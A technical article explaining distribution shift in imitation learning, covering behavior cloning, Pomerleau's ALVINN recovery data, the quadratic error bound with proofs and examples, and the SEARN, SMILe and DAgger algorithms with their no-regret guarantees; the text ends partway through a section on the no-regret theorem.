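# DAgger and distribution shift in imitation learning, from control to token sequences

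## What imitation learning is and why the learner changes its own inputs

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by copying an expert's. Engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate easily but find hard to write down as rules, such as driving a car or choosing footholds for a walking robot. The expert is often a person, but it can also be a larger model or a slow planning program whose choices a faster program should reproduce.

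In the oldest and clearest example of imitation learning, a person drives while a camera films the road and a computer records the steering angle. A standard learning algorithm uses the recorded pairs of images and angles to fit a function from images to angles, and that function then steers the car. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that when Stéphane Ross tried this in a video racing game, using linear regression on a simplified version of the screen image, the car quickly drove off the road. A linear function was adequate for the task, and the fitted function's error on images left out of training was close to its training error, so it had not simply memorised its examples. Training on a very large set of recordings did not fix the problem either.

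### Policies, states and costs

The standard vocabulary comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the DAgger algorithm. A state $s$ is the situation at one step of the task, here the car's position and heading on the road. An action $a$ is what the driver does in it, here a steering angle. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The expert is the policy to copy, written $\pi^*$. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps in one run. (Strictly, a camera image is an observation and not the full state, a difference that matters when the expert knows something the image does not show.)

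Each policy has its own state distribution. Let $d_\pi^t$ say how often each state occurs at step $t$ when $\pi$ has chosen all the actions before that step. The average over the whole run is

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

A careful driver's distribution puts nearly all its weight on views from the middle of the lane, while a poor driver's includes the verge.

The cost $C(s,a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad action $a$ is in state $s$; it might be 1 for every step that takes the car off the road and 0 otherwise. Write $C_\pi(s)$ for the expected cost of the action that $\pi$ picks in $s$. The total expected cost of a run is then

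$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[C_\pi(s)\big] = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big].$$

With the off-road cost, $J$ is the expected number of steps the car spends off the road. The performance gap is $J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)$, the learner's extra cost relative to the expert.

The learner usually cannot observe $C$. It has only the expert's actions, so it minimises a substitute loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ that measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$. For discrete actions this can be the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. For steering angles, the squared difference is a natural choice. The goal in driving is to avoid crashing, but the recording contains steering angles, so the learner is trained to match those as a means to that goal.

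### The step at which acting breaks the usual assumption

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A program that labels photographs fits this assumption well, because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change the next photograph it receives. Bagnell states the assumption in causal terms, as the predictions having no effect on the world. This is also why held-out error is normally a fair forecast of performance in use.

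A driving policy violates the assumption at its second step. The first state does not depend on the policy, because the car starts where it starts. The policy then picks an action, and the action moves the car. If $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the distribution at the next step is

$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s') = \sum_s d_\pi^t(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

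The policy $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side, so two policies with the same initial state distribution generally produce different state distributions from step two onwards. The test distribution therefore depends on the learned policy, and nobody can set it in advance.

In the racing game, the learner will sometimes make a small steering error. The car is then a little off centre, and the image looks unlike most of the training images. The learner is more likely to err on an unfamiliar image, and another error takes the car closer to the edge, where the images are even less familiar. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting guarantee on the learner's performance worsens with the square of the horizon. The same argument applies to a language model that writes one token at a time, because each output becomes part of its next input.

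### Two objectives

Behavior cloning is the plain method from the opening example, supervised training on the expert's recorded states and actions with no further interaction. It picks the policy, from the class $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can represent, with the lowest average loss on the expert's states:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{sup}} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] \qquad\text{(behavior cloning)}$$

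The learner will act in its own states, however, so the loss that matters is the average over those:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] \qquad\text{(the real goal)}$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript of $d$. If a policy agrees with the expert in every state that the expert can reach, it never leaves those states, so the two distributions are the same and both averages are zero. The distributions can differ only after the policy first disagrees with the expert.

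A drive of two steps is enough to see how far the objectives can part. The car starts in the centre of the lane. A right action keeps it there, and a wrong one puts it at the edge for step two. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy acts wrongly in the centre, let $q$ be the same probability at the edge, and let the loss in each state be the probability of a wrong action. The expert never leaves the centre, so the behavior cloning loss is simply $p$. The edge probability $q$ does not enter at all: a policy that always steers back from the edge and a policy that always steers into the ditch get the same score. On the learner's own states, step one contributes $p$, and step two contributes $(1-p)p$ from the centre and $pq$ from the edge. The average is

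$$\tfrac12\big[p+(1-p)p+pq\big] = p-\tfrac12p^2+\tfrac12pq .$$

Now $q$ counts, in proportion to how often the policy reaches the edge.

The same formula shows why the real goal is hard to optimise. A function is convex when its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a worse point. In the two-step drive, the loss in each state is linear in the policy's probabilities, and therefore convex, but the average loss over the learner's states is not convex. When $q=0$, a policy with $p=0$ scores 0 and a policy with $p=1$ scores 1/2, but the policy halfway between them scores 3/8, which is above the average of 1/4. This happens because of the term $-\tfrac12p^2$, which arises because the objective multiplies the loss in a state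 by the probability of reaching that state, and both factors depend on the same policy. Ross and colleagues point out that, in general, the objective is non-convex even if the loss is convex in the policy for every state.

How the world responds to actions is usually complex and unknown, so an engineer cannot compute $d_\pi$ and can only sample it by letting $\pi$ drive. Each change to the policy makes the old samples out of date. The recordings also lack the expert's actions in states that only the learner reached, so someone has to supply them. DAgger gets them by letting the learner act and asking the expert to label the states it visits.

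### How ALVINN learned to recover

Researchers met this problem in a real vehicle two decades before DAgger. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a Chevy van that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for experiments. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated scenes of the road in many positions and orientations, rather than on human driving. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau already planned to train on live human driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to see how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

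By 1990 Pomerleau had made the change. A person drove the van for about five minutes at roughly 4 miles per hour while the network trained, with the current camera image as input and the person's steering direction as the target. This is behavior cloning, and it brought the difficulty he had predicted. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover from misalignment, so better drivers produce narrower training data.

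In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) rejected an obvious fix, having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van veered away from the centre and on again while it returned, or the network would learn to veer. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

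Pomerleau generated the missing views with software, which turned each camera image into 14 more that showed the road as if the van were somewhere else on it. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* shifted the image seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, while the thesis used random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The software calculated each pixel's new position using perspective geometry and the camera's known height, assuming that the ground was flat.

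A shifted image also needs a new steering label, because the driver's actual angle was right only for the actual position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the middle of the road a fixed distance ahead, about as far as the van would travel in two to three seconds. The label for a shifted image was the arc that would bring the van from its apparent position to that same point. If the point lies a distance $l$ ahead and $d$ to the side of where the van would end up by going straight, the radius of the arc is

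$$r = \frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}.$$

When the van appears too far to the right, the label therefore steers it left. The formula supplies labels in place of an expert for states that the human never visited.

Pomerleau tested the method on a paved bicycle path. Three networks trained on one 150-metre stretch, which ended in a long right turn, and then drove 100 metres of a different stretch. The network trained only on raw images soon ran off the right side. The network with shifted and rotated images completed the course, but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third network also kept a buffer of 200 earlier examples, balanced between left and right turns, and averaged 2.7 centimetres from centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres. All three networks processed the same number of images, so the gain came from more varied data. The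 test is weaker evidence about recovery, because Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the right turn at the end of training, which had biased it towards steering right. A shortage of recovery examples may or may not have contributed.

Manufactured data can introduce a new mismatch with real data. Shifting an image leaves a blank strip along one side, which Pomerleau's first method filled by smearing the nearest pixels sideways. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real images have no smear, and the network drove poorly. Filling the strip along the direction of the road, rather than sideways, cut the steering error on 100 real test images by 37%.

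The remedy works because, on a road, a camera model and a rule for steering back to the centre are both easy to write down. It covers only the errors that the designer thought of. Pomerleau chose the size of the shifts by trial, so their range need not match how far a given network actually strays. In the notation above, he minimised the loss over a distribution wider than $d_{\pi^*}$, as a guess at $d_\pi$. The guess was good enough for lane keeping, and later work reused the idea. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Testa and colleagues, 2016) used images from a left and a right camera to simulate off-centre positions, adjusted the steering command to match, and again treated the ground as flat.

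### Shifts that come from outside

The phrase "distribution shift" more often refers to a change in the world that the learner did not cause, such as snow covering the road or a hospital buying a new scanner. ALVINN faced this kind of shift too. One network had trained on less than two miles of highway with grass along the left side, and its steering depended heavily on the size of the dark patch that the grass made in the corner of the image. On test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, its steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau judged that it would have driven off the road there. Another network learned to drive a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and Pomerleau found that it swerved from side to side when it drove the same road in the other direction, with the ditch on the left.

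Pomerleau described the guardrail and the missing recovery examples as analogous problems, both due to too little variety in the training data. But their causes differ, which matters when choosing a remedy. The guardrail is there even when a human drives, so recording more ordinary driving on more roads would eventually include it. A good human driver rarely drifts to the edge of the lane, so more hours of good driving would hardly ever show the view from there. Retraining doesn't move the guardrail, but it does change the policy's errors and therefore the states it reaches, so data collected to correct the old policy may not fit the new one.

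On the road, each kind of shift can lead to the other. For example, if a guardrail the network has never seen causes one bad steering command, the van ends up off centre, in a position where no human driver had put it.

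## Proof that small mistakes can grow with the square of the task length

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in one of every thousand states that the expert visits. If it encountered only the states the expert visits, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a run of 100 steps. It can make many more when its own actions determine which states it visits, and in 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved how much these mistakes can reduce performance in the worst case.

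### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average 0-1 loss on the expert's states, which is the probability that the two would choose different actions there:

$$\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

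Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

The bound holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, so an engineer can use it without knowing the true cost. Held-out demonstrations are enough to estimate $\epsilon$. If a single step can cost up to $L$, the bound becomes $LT^2\epsilon$, which is the form in *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of notes from a Columbia University course.

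On fixed inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$, so the bound of $T^2\epsilon$ is larger by a factor of $T$. Doubling the task length quadruples the bound, so the error rate must fall to a quarter of its previous value to keep the bound unchanged. Since the total cost of a run cannot exceed $T$, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/T$. For a task of 1,000 steps, this means the policy must match the expert in more than 99.9% of the expert's states.

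*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, by Syed and Schapire, gave a similar analysis at about the same time, and its proof is the quickest. One of the expert's runs is good if the learner would have chosen the same action at every step, and bad otherwise. The chance of a bad run is at most the sum of the error rates at the $T$ steps, which is $T\epsilon$. The learner reproduces the good runs exactly and loses at most $T$ on the bad ones, so on average it loses at most $T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

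### The proof step by step

A longer proof also shows which mistakes matter most. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University, gives the proof for a learner with the same error rate at every step, but the argument works without that assumption. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in a state the expert reaches at step $t$. Since $\epsilon$ is the average of these rates, $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_T=T\epsilon$.

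If the learner and the expert start in the same state and chance events turn out the same way for both, they pass through the same states as long as they choose the same actions.

1. *The chance of a mistake by step $t$.* When the learner first disagrees with the expert, at step $i$ say, it is still in a state that the expert has also reached. The probability that the first disagreement falls at step $i$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_i$. (It can be smaller, because $\epsilon_i$ includes runs on which the learner would already have gone wrong.) Adding up the steps, the chance of at least one mistake by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$.

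2. *The extra cost at step $t$.* If the learner has made no mistake up to and including step $t$, it is in the expert's state, takes the expert's action and pays the expert's cost. If it has made one, it pays at most 1 more than the expert. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore no larger than the probability from step 1 of the proof.

3. *The sum over the run.* Adding the extra costs gives

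$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i=\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\epsilon_i\le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i=T^2\epsilon .$$

The middle expression counts each step's error rate once for that step and once for every later step. A mistake at the first step can add $T$ to the total, while one at the last step can add only 1. If the error rate is $\epsilon$ at every step, the middle expression equals $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\epsilon$ on a long task. In *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) get $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$ because they count only the steps after a mistake.

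The second step of the proof is pessimistic because it assumes the full cost of 1 at every time step after the first mistake, whatever the learner does there. Two examples show that $T^2$ cannot be replaced with something smaller without further assumptions, though a better bound might be possible if learners always recovered quickly.

### Kääriäinen's example: a learner that copies its last output

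The older example comes from sequence labelling, where a program labels each item in a sequence, such as each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The program often uses the previous label as an input when choosing the next one. It is given the correct previous label in training but has to rely on its own output in use. Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with showing in 2006 that the expected number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the sequence length.

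In Sokolov's version, every label is 0 or 1 and all the true labels in a sequence are the same. The learner starts with a correct label and produces $T$ more. Each time, it copies the previous label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and flips it with probability $\epsilon$. In training, the previous label is always correct, so the learner's error rate is only $\epsilon$. But it copies wrong labels with the same probability as correct ones, so after one flip, every label is wrong until the learner flips again.

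Let $q_t$ be the probability that output $t$ is wrong, with $q_0=0$ for the correct starting label. An output is wrong if the learner copied a wrong label or flipped a right one, so

$$q_t=(1-\epsilon)\,q_{t-1}+\epsilon\,(1-q_{t-1})=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,q_{t-1}.$$

Subtracting both sides from $\tfrac12$ gives $\tfrac12-q_t=(1-2\epsilon)\big(\tfrac12-q_{t-1}\big)$. The distance from one half shrinks by the same factor at every step, and therefore

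$$q_t=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big].$$

The expected number of mistakes is the sum of these probabilities. The formula for a geometric series turns it into

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t=\frac T2-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-2\epsilon)^t=\frac T2+\frac12-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the formula gives these values:

| Sequence length $T$ | Expected mistakes with correct previous labels, $T\epsilon$ | Expected mistakes with the learner's own labels | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
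|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

From 10 labels to 100, the expected number of mistakes rises by a factor of about 86, close to the factor of 100 for exact quadratic growth. The growth slows once the length passes $1/\epsilon$, which is 1,000 here. By then the learner is wrong about half the time, so the number of mistakes rises in proportion to the length. Quadratic growth therefore describes tasks that are short compared with $1/\epsilon$, the same range in which the theorem is informative.

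The runs behind the average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 labels are also uneven. In about 90% of them, the learner never flips and makes no mistakes. In the rest, it makes about 50 on average, because the first flip can come at any point and usually makes every later label wrong.

For small $\epsilon$, the formula is approximately $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is the proof's upper bound for a constant error rate. At 100 labels that bound is 5.05, and the example falls below it only because a second flip sometimes undoes the first. So even the constant in the bound cannot be improved for learners of this kind.

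Vodrahalli gives a variant in which the learner seems to know the right rule. In each round it sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. In the first round the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, the rule is exclusive-or, so the correct button is 1 if the picture and the previous button differ, and 0 if they are the same. For the example to work, "the previous button" must mean the one that was correct, while the learner knows only which one it pressed. The two are always the same on the expert's runs, but they differ after the learner slips once. It then applies the right rule and gets every answer wrong until a second slip cancels the first. If the learner slips with probability $\epsilon$ in each round, the expected number of mistakes follows the same formula as in Kääriäinen's example.

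### Ross and Bagnell's example: one wrong turn at the start

Ross and Bagnell built a control problem that reaches the bound of $T^2\epsilon$ exactly. It has three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Every run starts in $s_0$, where $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ and $a_2$ to $s_2$. The expert takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and then $a_2$ in $s_1$, where it stays for the rest of the run. It would take $a_1$ in $s_2$, but it never goes there. The expert's state distribution is therefore $1/T$ on $s_0$, $(T-1)/T$ on $s_1$ and 0 on $s_2$.

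The learner takes the correct action in $s_0$ with probability $1-\epsilon T$, and always takes $a_2$ in the other two states. (This requires $\epsilon\le 1/T$, since a probability cannot be negative.) Its average error on the expert's states is

$$\frac1T\cdot\epsilon T+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot 0+0\cdot 1=\epsilon .$$

The last term matters most. The learner is always wrong in $s_2$, but the expert never visits that state, so behavior cloning could return this policy with a measured error of only $\epsilon$.

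Now let each wrong action have cost 1. With probability $1-\epsilon T$ the learner reaches $s_1$ and incurs no cost. With probability $\epsilon T$ it goes to $s_2$, keeps choosing $a_2$, stays there and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The expected cost is $\epsilon T\cdot T=T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the learner goes to $s_2$ in one run out of ten and chooses wrongly at all 100 steps, for an average cost of 10. That is about twice the figure in Kääriäinen's example at the same error rate, because here all of the error falls on the first step, where a mistake affects the whole run.

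The expected cost in this example is so high because the learner never recovers from its first mistake. Suppose instead that $a_1$ led from $s_2$ to $s_1$, and that a second learner acted the same way in $s_0$ and $s_1$ but took $a_1$ in $s_2$. A wrong turn would cost this learner 1 instead of $T$, so its expected cost would be $\epsilon T$, or 0.1 instead of 10. Both learners have the same error on the expert's states, so we cannot tell them apart using demonstrations, as with the edge of the lane in the two-step drive.

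### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem uses 0-1 loss, which counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This suits tasks with a short list of actions. A learned steering angle will almost never exactly equal the driver's, so its 0-1 loss is close to 1 and the bound is useless even if the car drives well.

A learner can also have a large $\epsilon$ without a large performance gap when the expert acts at random. Syed and Schapire describe an expert that chooses between two equally good actions by tossing a fair coin. A deterministic learner that always takes one of them disagrees with the expert half the time but performs just as well.

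Ross and Bagnell's theorem also takes $\epsilon$ as given. In practice it depends on how many demonstrations the learner has and which policies it can represent. Successive steps of one run are not independent examples, which makes it harder to work out how many demonstrations are needed. Syed and Schapire point out that $m$ separate runs give the learner, for each step, $m$ independent examples of what the expert does. The learner can therefore train a separate classifier for each step, and standard learning theory gives a number of runs that will, with high probability, bring each classifier's error within a chosen margin of the best in its class. More runs shrink this margin but do not reduce the error of the best classifier, which stays above zero if the class cannot represent the expert.

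To guarantee a performance gap of at most 1, the theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be at most 0.0001 over 100 steps and at most 0.000001 over 1,000 steps. The number of demonstrations needed to reach these values depends on how quickly $\epsilon$ falls as data accumulate, so longer tasks do not necessarily need vastly more of them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, later gave conditions under which the required number does not grow with task length, using an analysis based on log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action).

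Even with $\epsilon$ fixed, the actual gap can be far below $T^2\epsilon$. A small change to Kääriäinen's example shows how far. Let the learner still spoil a correct label with probability $\epsilon$, but let it correct a wrong one with some other probability $r$. The chance of a wrong output becomes

$$q_t=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+r}\Big[1-(1-\epsilon-r)^t\Big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 labels, a learner that never corrects itself makes about 4.9 mistakes on average. The average falls to 0.9 if $r$ is 0.1, and to 0.2 if $r$ is one half, which is twice what the learner would make with correct inputs. Once the sequence is much longer than the typical recovery time, $1/r$, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$.

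The harm a mistake does depends on the task as well as the learner. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but a misstep that does little harm on the field may be fatal on the ridge. This difference enters DAgger's guarantees as recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

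In the labelling example, the expert would recover from a mistake at once by giving the correct label at the next step. The learner's chance of recovery, $r$, could still be anything, because the expert's recordings contain no wrong labels to recover from.

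## DAgger and its predecessors: the algorithms and their guarantees

The most useful states to label are those the final policy will visit, but they aren't known until training ends. DAgger and its immediate predecessors therefore alternate between running a policy and training on expert labels for the states it reached. They differ mainly in what they carry over from one round to the next.

### SEARN, Forward Training and SMILe

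Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, proposed SEARN for problems in which a program builds a complex output, such as a labelled sentence, one decision at a time. The correct output is known during training, so the program can work out the best next decision from any partial output, including one that already contains mistakes. SEARN starts with a policy that makes these best decisions, which serves as the expert, and gradually replaces it with learned classifiers. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on the training examples. At every state it tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the output, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. It then trains a classifier on these differences. The updated policy makes each decision using the new classifier with probability $\beta$ and the old policy otherwise.

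The guarantee requires a very small $\beta$. The recorded costs assume that the new classifier makes one decision and the old policy makes the rest. Over $T$ decisions, the new classifier acts more than once with probability at most $\tfrac12T^2\beta^2$, and in those runs the costs no longer describe what happens. To keep the total harm small, the theorem sets $\beta=1/T^3$ and requires $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, which is about 9.2 million for 100 decisions. Daumé and colleagues call these choices pessimistic because they assume that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy. In practice, the researchers tuned $\beta$ on held-out data. Trying every action is a harder obstacle outside language processing, because a robot would have to return to the same state once for each action and finish the task from there.

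Ross and Bagnell (2010) proposed two algorithms that need only the expert's action in each state. The first, Forward Training, uses a separate policy for each time step. It trains the first policy on the initial states and runs it for one step. The expert then labels the resulting states, which are used to train the second policy, and the process repeats for each later step. The states at step $t$ depend only on policies that are already final, so each policy trains on exactly the distribution of states it will encounter. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and stopping early leaves the later steps without a policy.

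SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) returns to a single policy, a random mixture of the expert and the learned policies. At first the expert chooses every action. In round $n$, SMILe trains a new policy to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture reaches, then transfers probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ from the expert to the new policy. After $n$ rounds, the expert's share is $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value Ross and colleagues used, the expert still makes 12% of the decisions after 20 rounds.

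The finished policy must act without the expert, so SMILe removes the expert and rescales the other weights. After 20 rounds at $\alpha=0.1$, the first policy in the mixture, which is plain behavior cloning, has a weight of 11%. The twentieth has a weight of only 1.5%, although it trained on states much closer to those the mixture now visits. The mixture picks a policy at random at each step, so it can pick one of the poor early ones, which makes the controller unsteady. The guarantee also requires $\alpha$ to be of order $1/T^2$ and the number of rounds of order $T^2\log T$.

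### DAgger line by line

DAgger keeps old data instead of old policies, so it can end with one deterministic policy. Its steps are as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$ from the class $\Pi$.
2. In round $i$, form the policy that will act, $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner chooses it otherwise.
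3. Run $\pi_i$ for $T$ steps, once or several times, and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the expert for its action in every recorded state, which gives the dataset $\mathcal D_i=\{(s,\pi^*(s))\}$.
5. Add $\mathcal D_i$ to $\mathcal D$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever $\hat\pi_i$ does best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and $\hat\pi_2$ is the behavior cloning policy. The simplest version sets $\beta_i=0$ from the second round on, which gives the learner full control while the expert only labels each state with the action it would have taken. For example, if the learner steers a car towards the verge when the expert would have steered back, the car moves towards the verge, but the dataset records the command to steer back.

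A slower handover, such as $\beta_i=p^{i-1}$ for some $p$ below 1, can help because the first policies are trained on little data. They may make so many mistakes that they mostly visit states a better policy would never reach. An occasional action from the expert helps the run recover from these mistakes.

In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, the learner entered the state missing from the demonstrations once in every ten runs, so a few dozen runs of DAgger would almost certainly give the expert a chance to label it. DAgger therefore removes the need to guess how far the learner will stray, which Pomerleau had to do.

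### Why this is Follow-The-Leader

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, a branch of learning theory that makes no assumption about where the data come from. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi_i$, an opponent then reveals a loss function $\ell_i$, and the learner pays $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$. The regret after $N$ rounds is the average loss of the policies played minus that of the best single policy in hindsight:

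$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi).$$

An algorithm is no-regret if it drives $\gamma_N$ to zero as $N$ grows, whatever losses the opponent picks.

For DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is the average disagreement with the expert over the states visited in that round, $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. The task is the opponent, because it determines which states the learner's chosen policy visits and is judged on. Follow-The-Leader, the oldest strategy in online learning, plays the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. Training on the combined dataset does the same, because the labelled states from each earlier round add that round's loss to the total.

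Follow-The-Leader can fail badly, for example when the learner chooses a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the losses are $x/2$, then $-x$, $x$, $-x$ and so on. After the first round the leader is $-1$, which incurs a loss of 1 in the second round. The leader then becomes $1$, which incurs a loss of 1 in the third. The learner keeps losing 1 in every later round, while choosing 0 throughout would have incurred no loss.

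A strongly convex loss rules this out. Such a loss curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. With squared error, for example, the leader is the mean of the past targets, and one more target shifts a mean of $n$ numbers by only about $1/n$. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give a short proof for the general case. Let $x_n$ be the parameters of the leader going into round $n$, and let $f_{1:n}$ be the sum of the first $n$ losses. Rearranging the total loss gives

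$$\sum_{n=1}^N f_n(x_n)-\min_x f_{1:N}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^N\big[f_{1:n}(x_n)-f_{1:n}(x_{n+1})\big].$$

Each term on the right is the amount by which the leader could have improved by knowing one more loss. If a single loss has curvature at least $a$, then $f_{1:n}$ has curvature at least $na$. Its slope at $x_n$ comes only from the newest loss, because $x_n$ already minimises the others. If that slope is at most $G$, the term is at most $G^2/(2an)$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ is at most $\ln N+1$, so

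$$\gamma_N\le\frac{G^2}{2a}\cdot\frac{\ln N+1}{N}.$$

### Recoverability and the price of a mistake

Low regret says something about disagreement with the expert. A separate theorem turns disagreement into task cost, and it needs a measure of how much harm one wrong action can do. Let $Q^*_k(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of the last $k$ steps if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert acts from then on. The recoverability $u$ is the smallest number for which

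$$Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*)\le u$$

holds for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step. Newer papers write $\mu$ for it. In Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, the definition covers every state of the task and also limits how much better than the expert's an action can be.

If a step costs 1 for disagreeing with the expert and 0 otherwise, $u$ is at most 1, because the expert acts at every later step and never disagrees with itself. If a wrong action adds a cost of 1 immediately and the added cost halves at each later step, $u$ is at most $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, however long the task. If a walker falls off a mountain ridge at the first step and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, $u$ is $T$.

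Now let $e=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$ be the learner's loss on its own states, where $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss or something at least as large. Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uTe.$$

The proof swaps the expert for the learner one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner, and

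$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

The policies $\pi_{1:t}$ and $\pi_{1:t-1}$ both follow the learner up to step $t-1$, so both arrive at step $t$ with the learner's state distribution $d_\pi^t$. At step $t$ the first takes the learner's action and the second the expert's. After that the expert acts in both. The difference in their costs is therefore

$$J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi)-Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*)\big].$$

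The bracket is zero when the two actions agree and at most $u$ when they differ. Its expectation is at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement, which is no larger than $u\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi^t}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. Summing this bound over the $T$ steps gives $uTe$.

With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, the gap is at most 0.1 if $u=1$ and at most 0.5 if $u=5$. But $e$ can be far larger than $\epsilon$, the error on the expert's states. In the three-state example, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $e$ is 0.1. With $u=1$, the theorem's bound on the gap is then $100\times0.1=10$, which equals the learner's cost.

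### The no-regret theorem

The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low loss on the states that policy visits. One complication is that the data in round $i$ come from $\pi_i$, a mixture of the expert and $\hat\pi_i$, while the guarantee concerns $\hat\pi_i$ acting alone.

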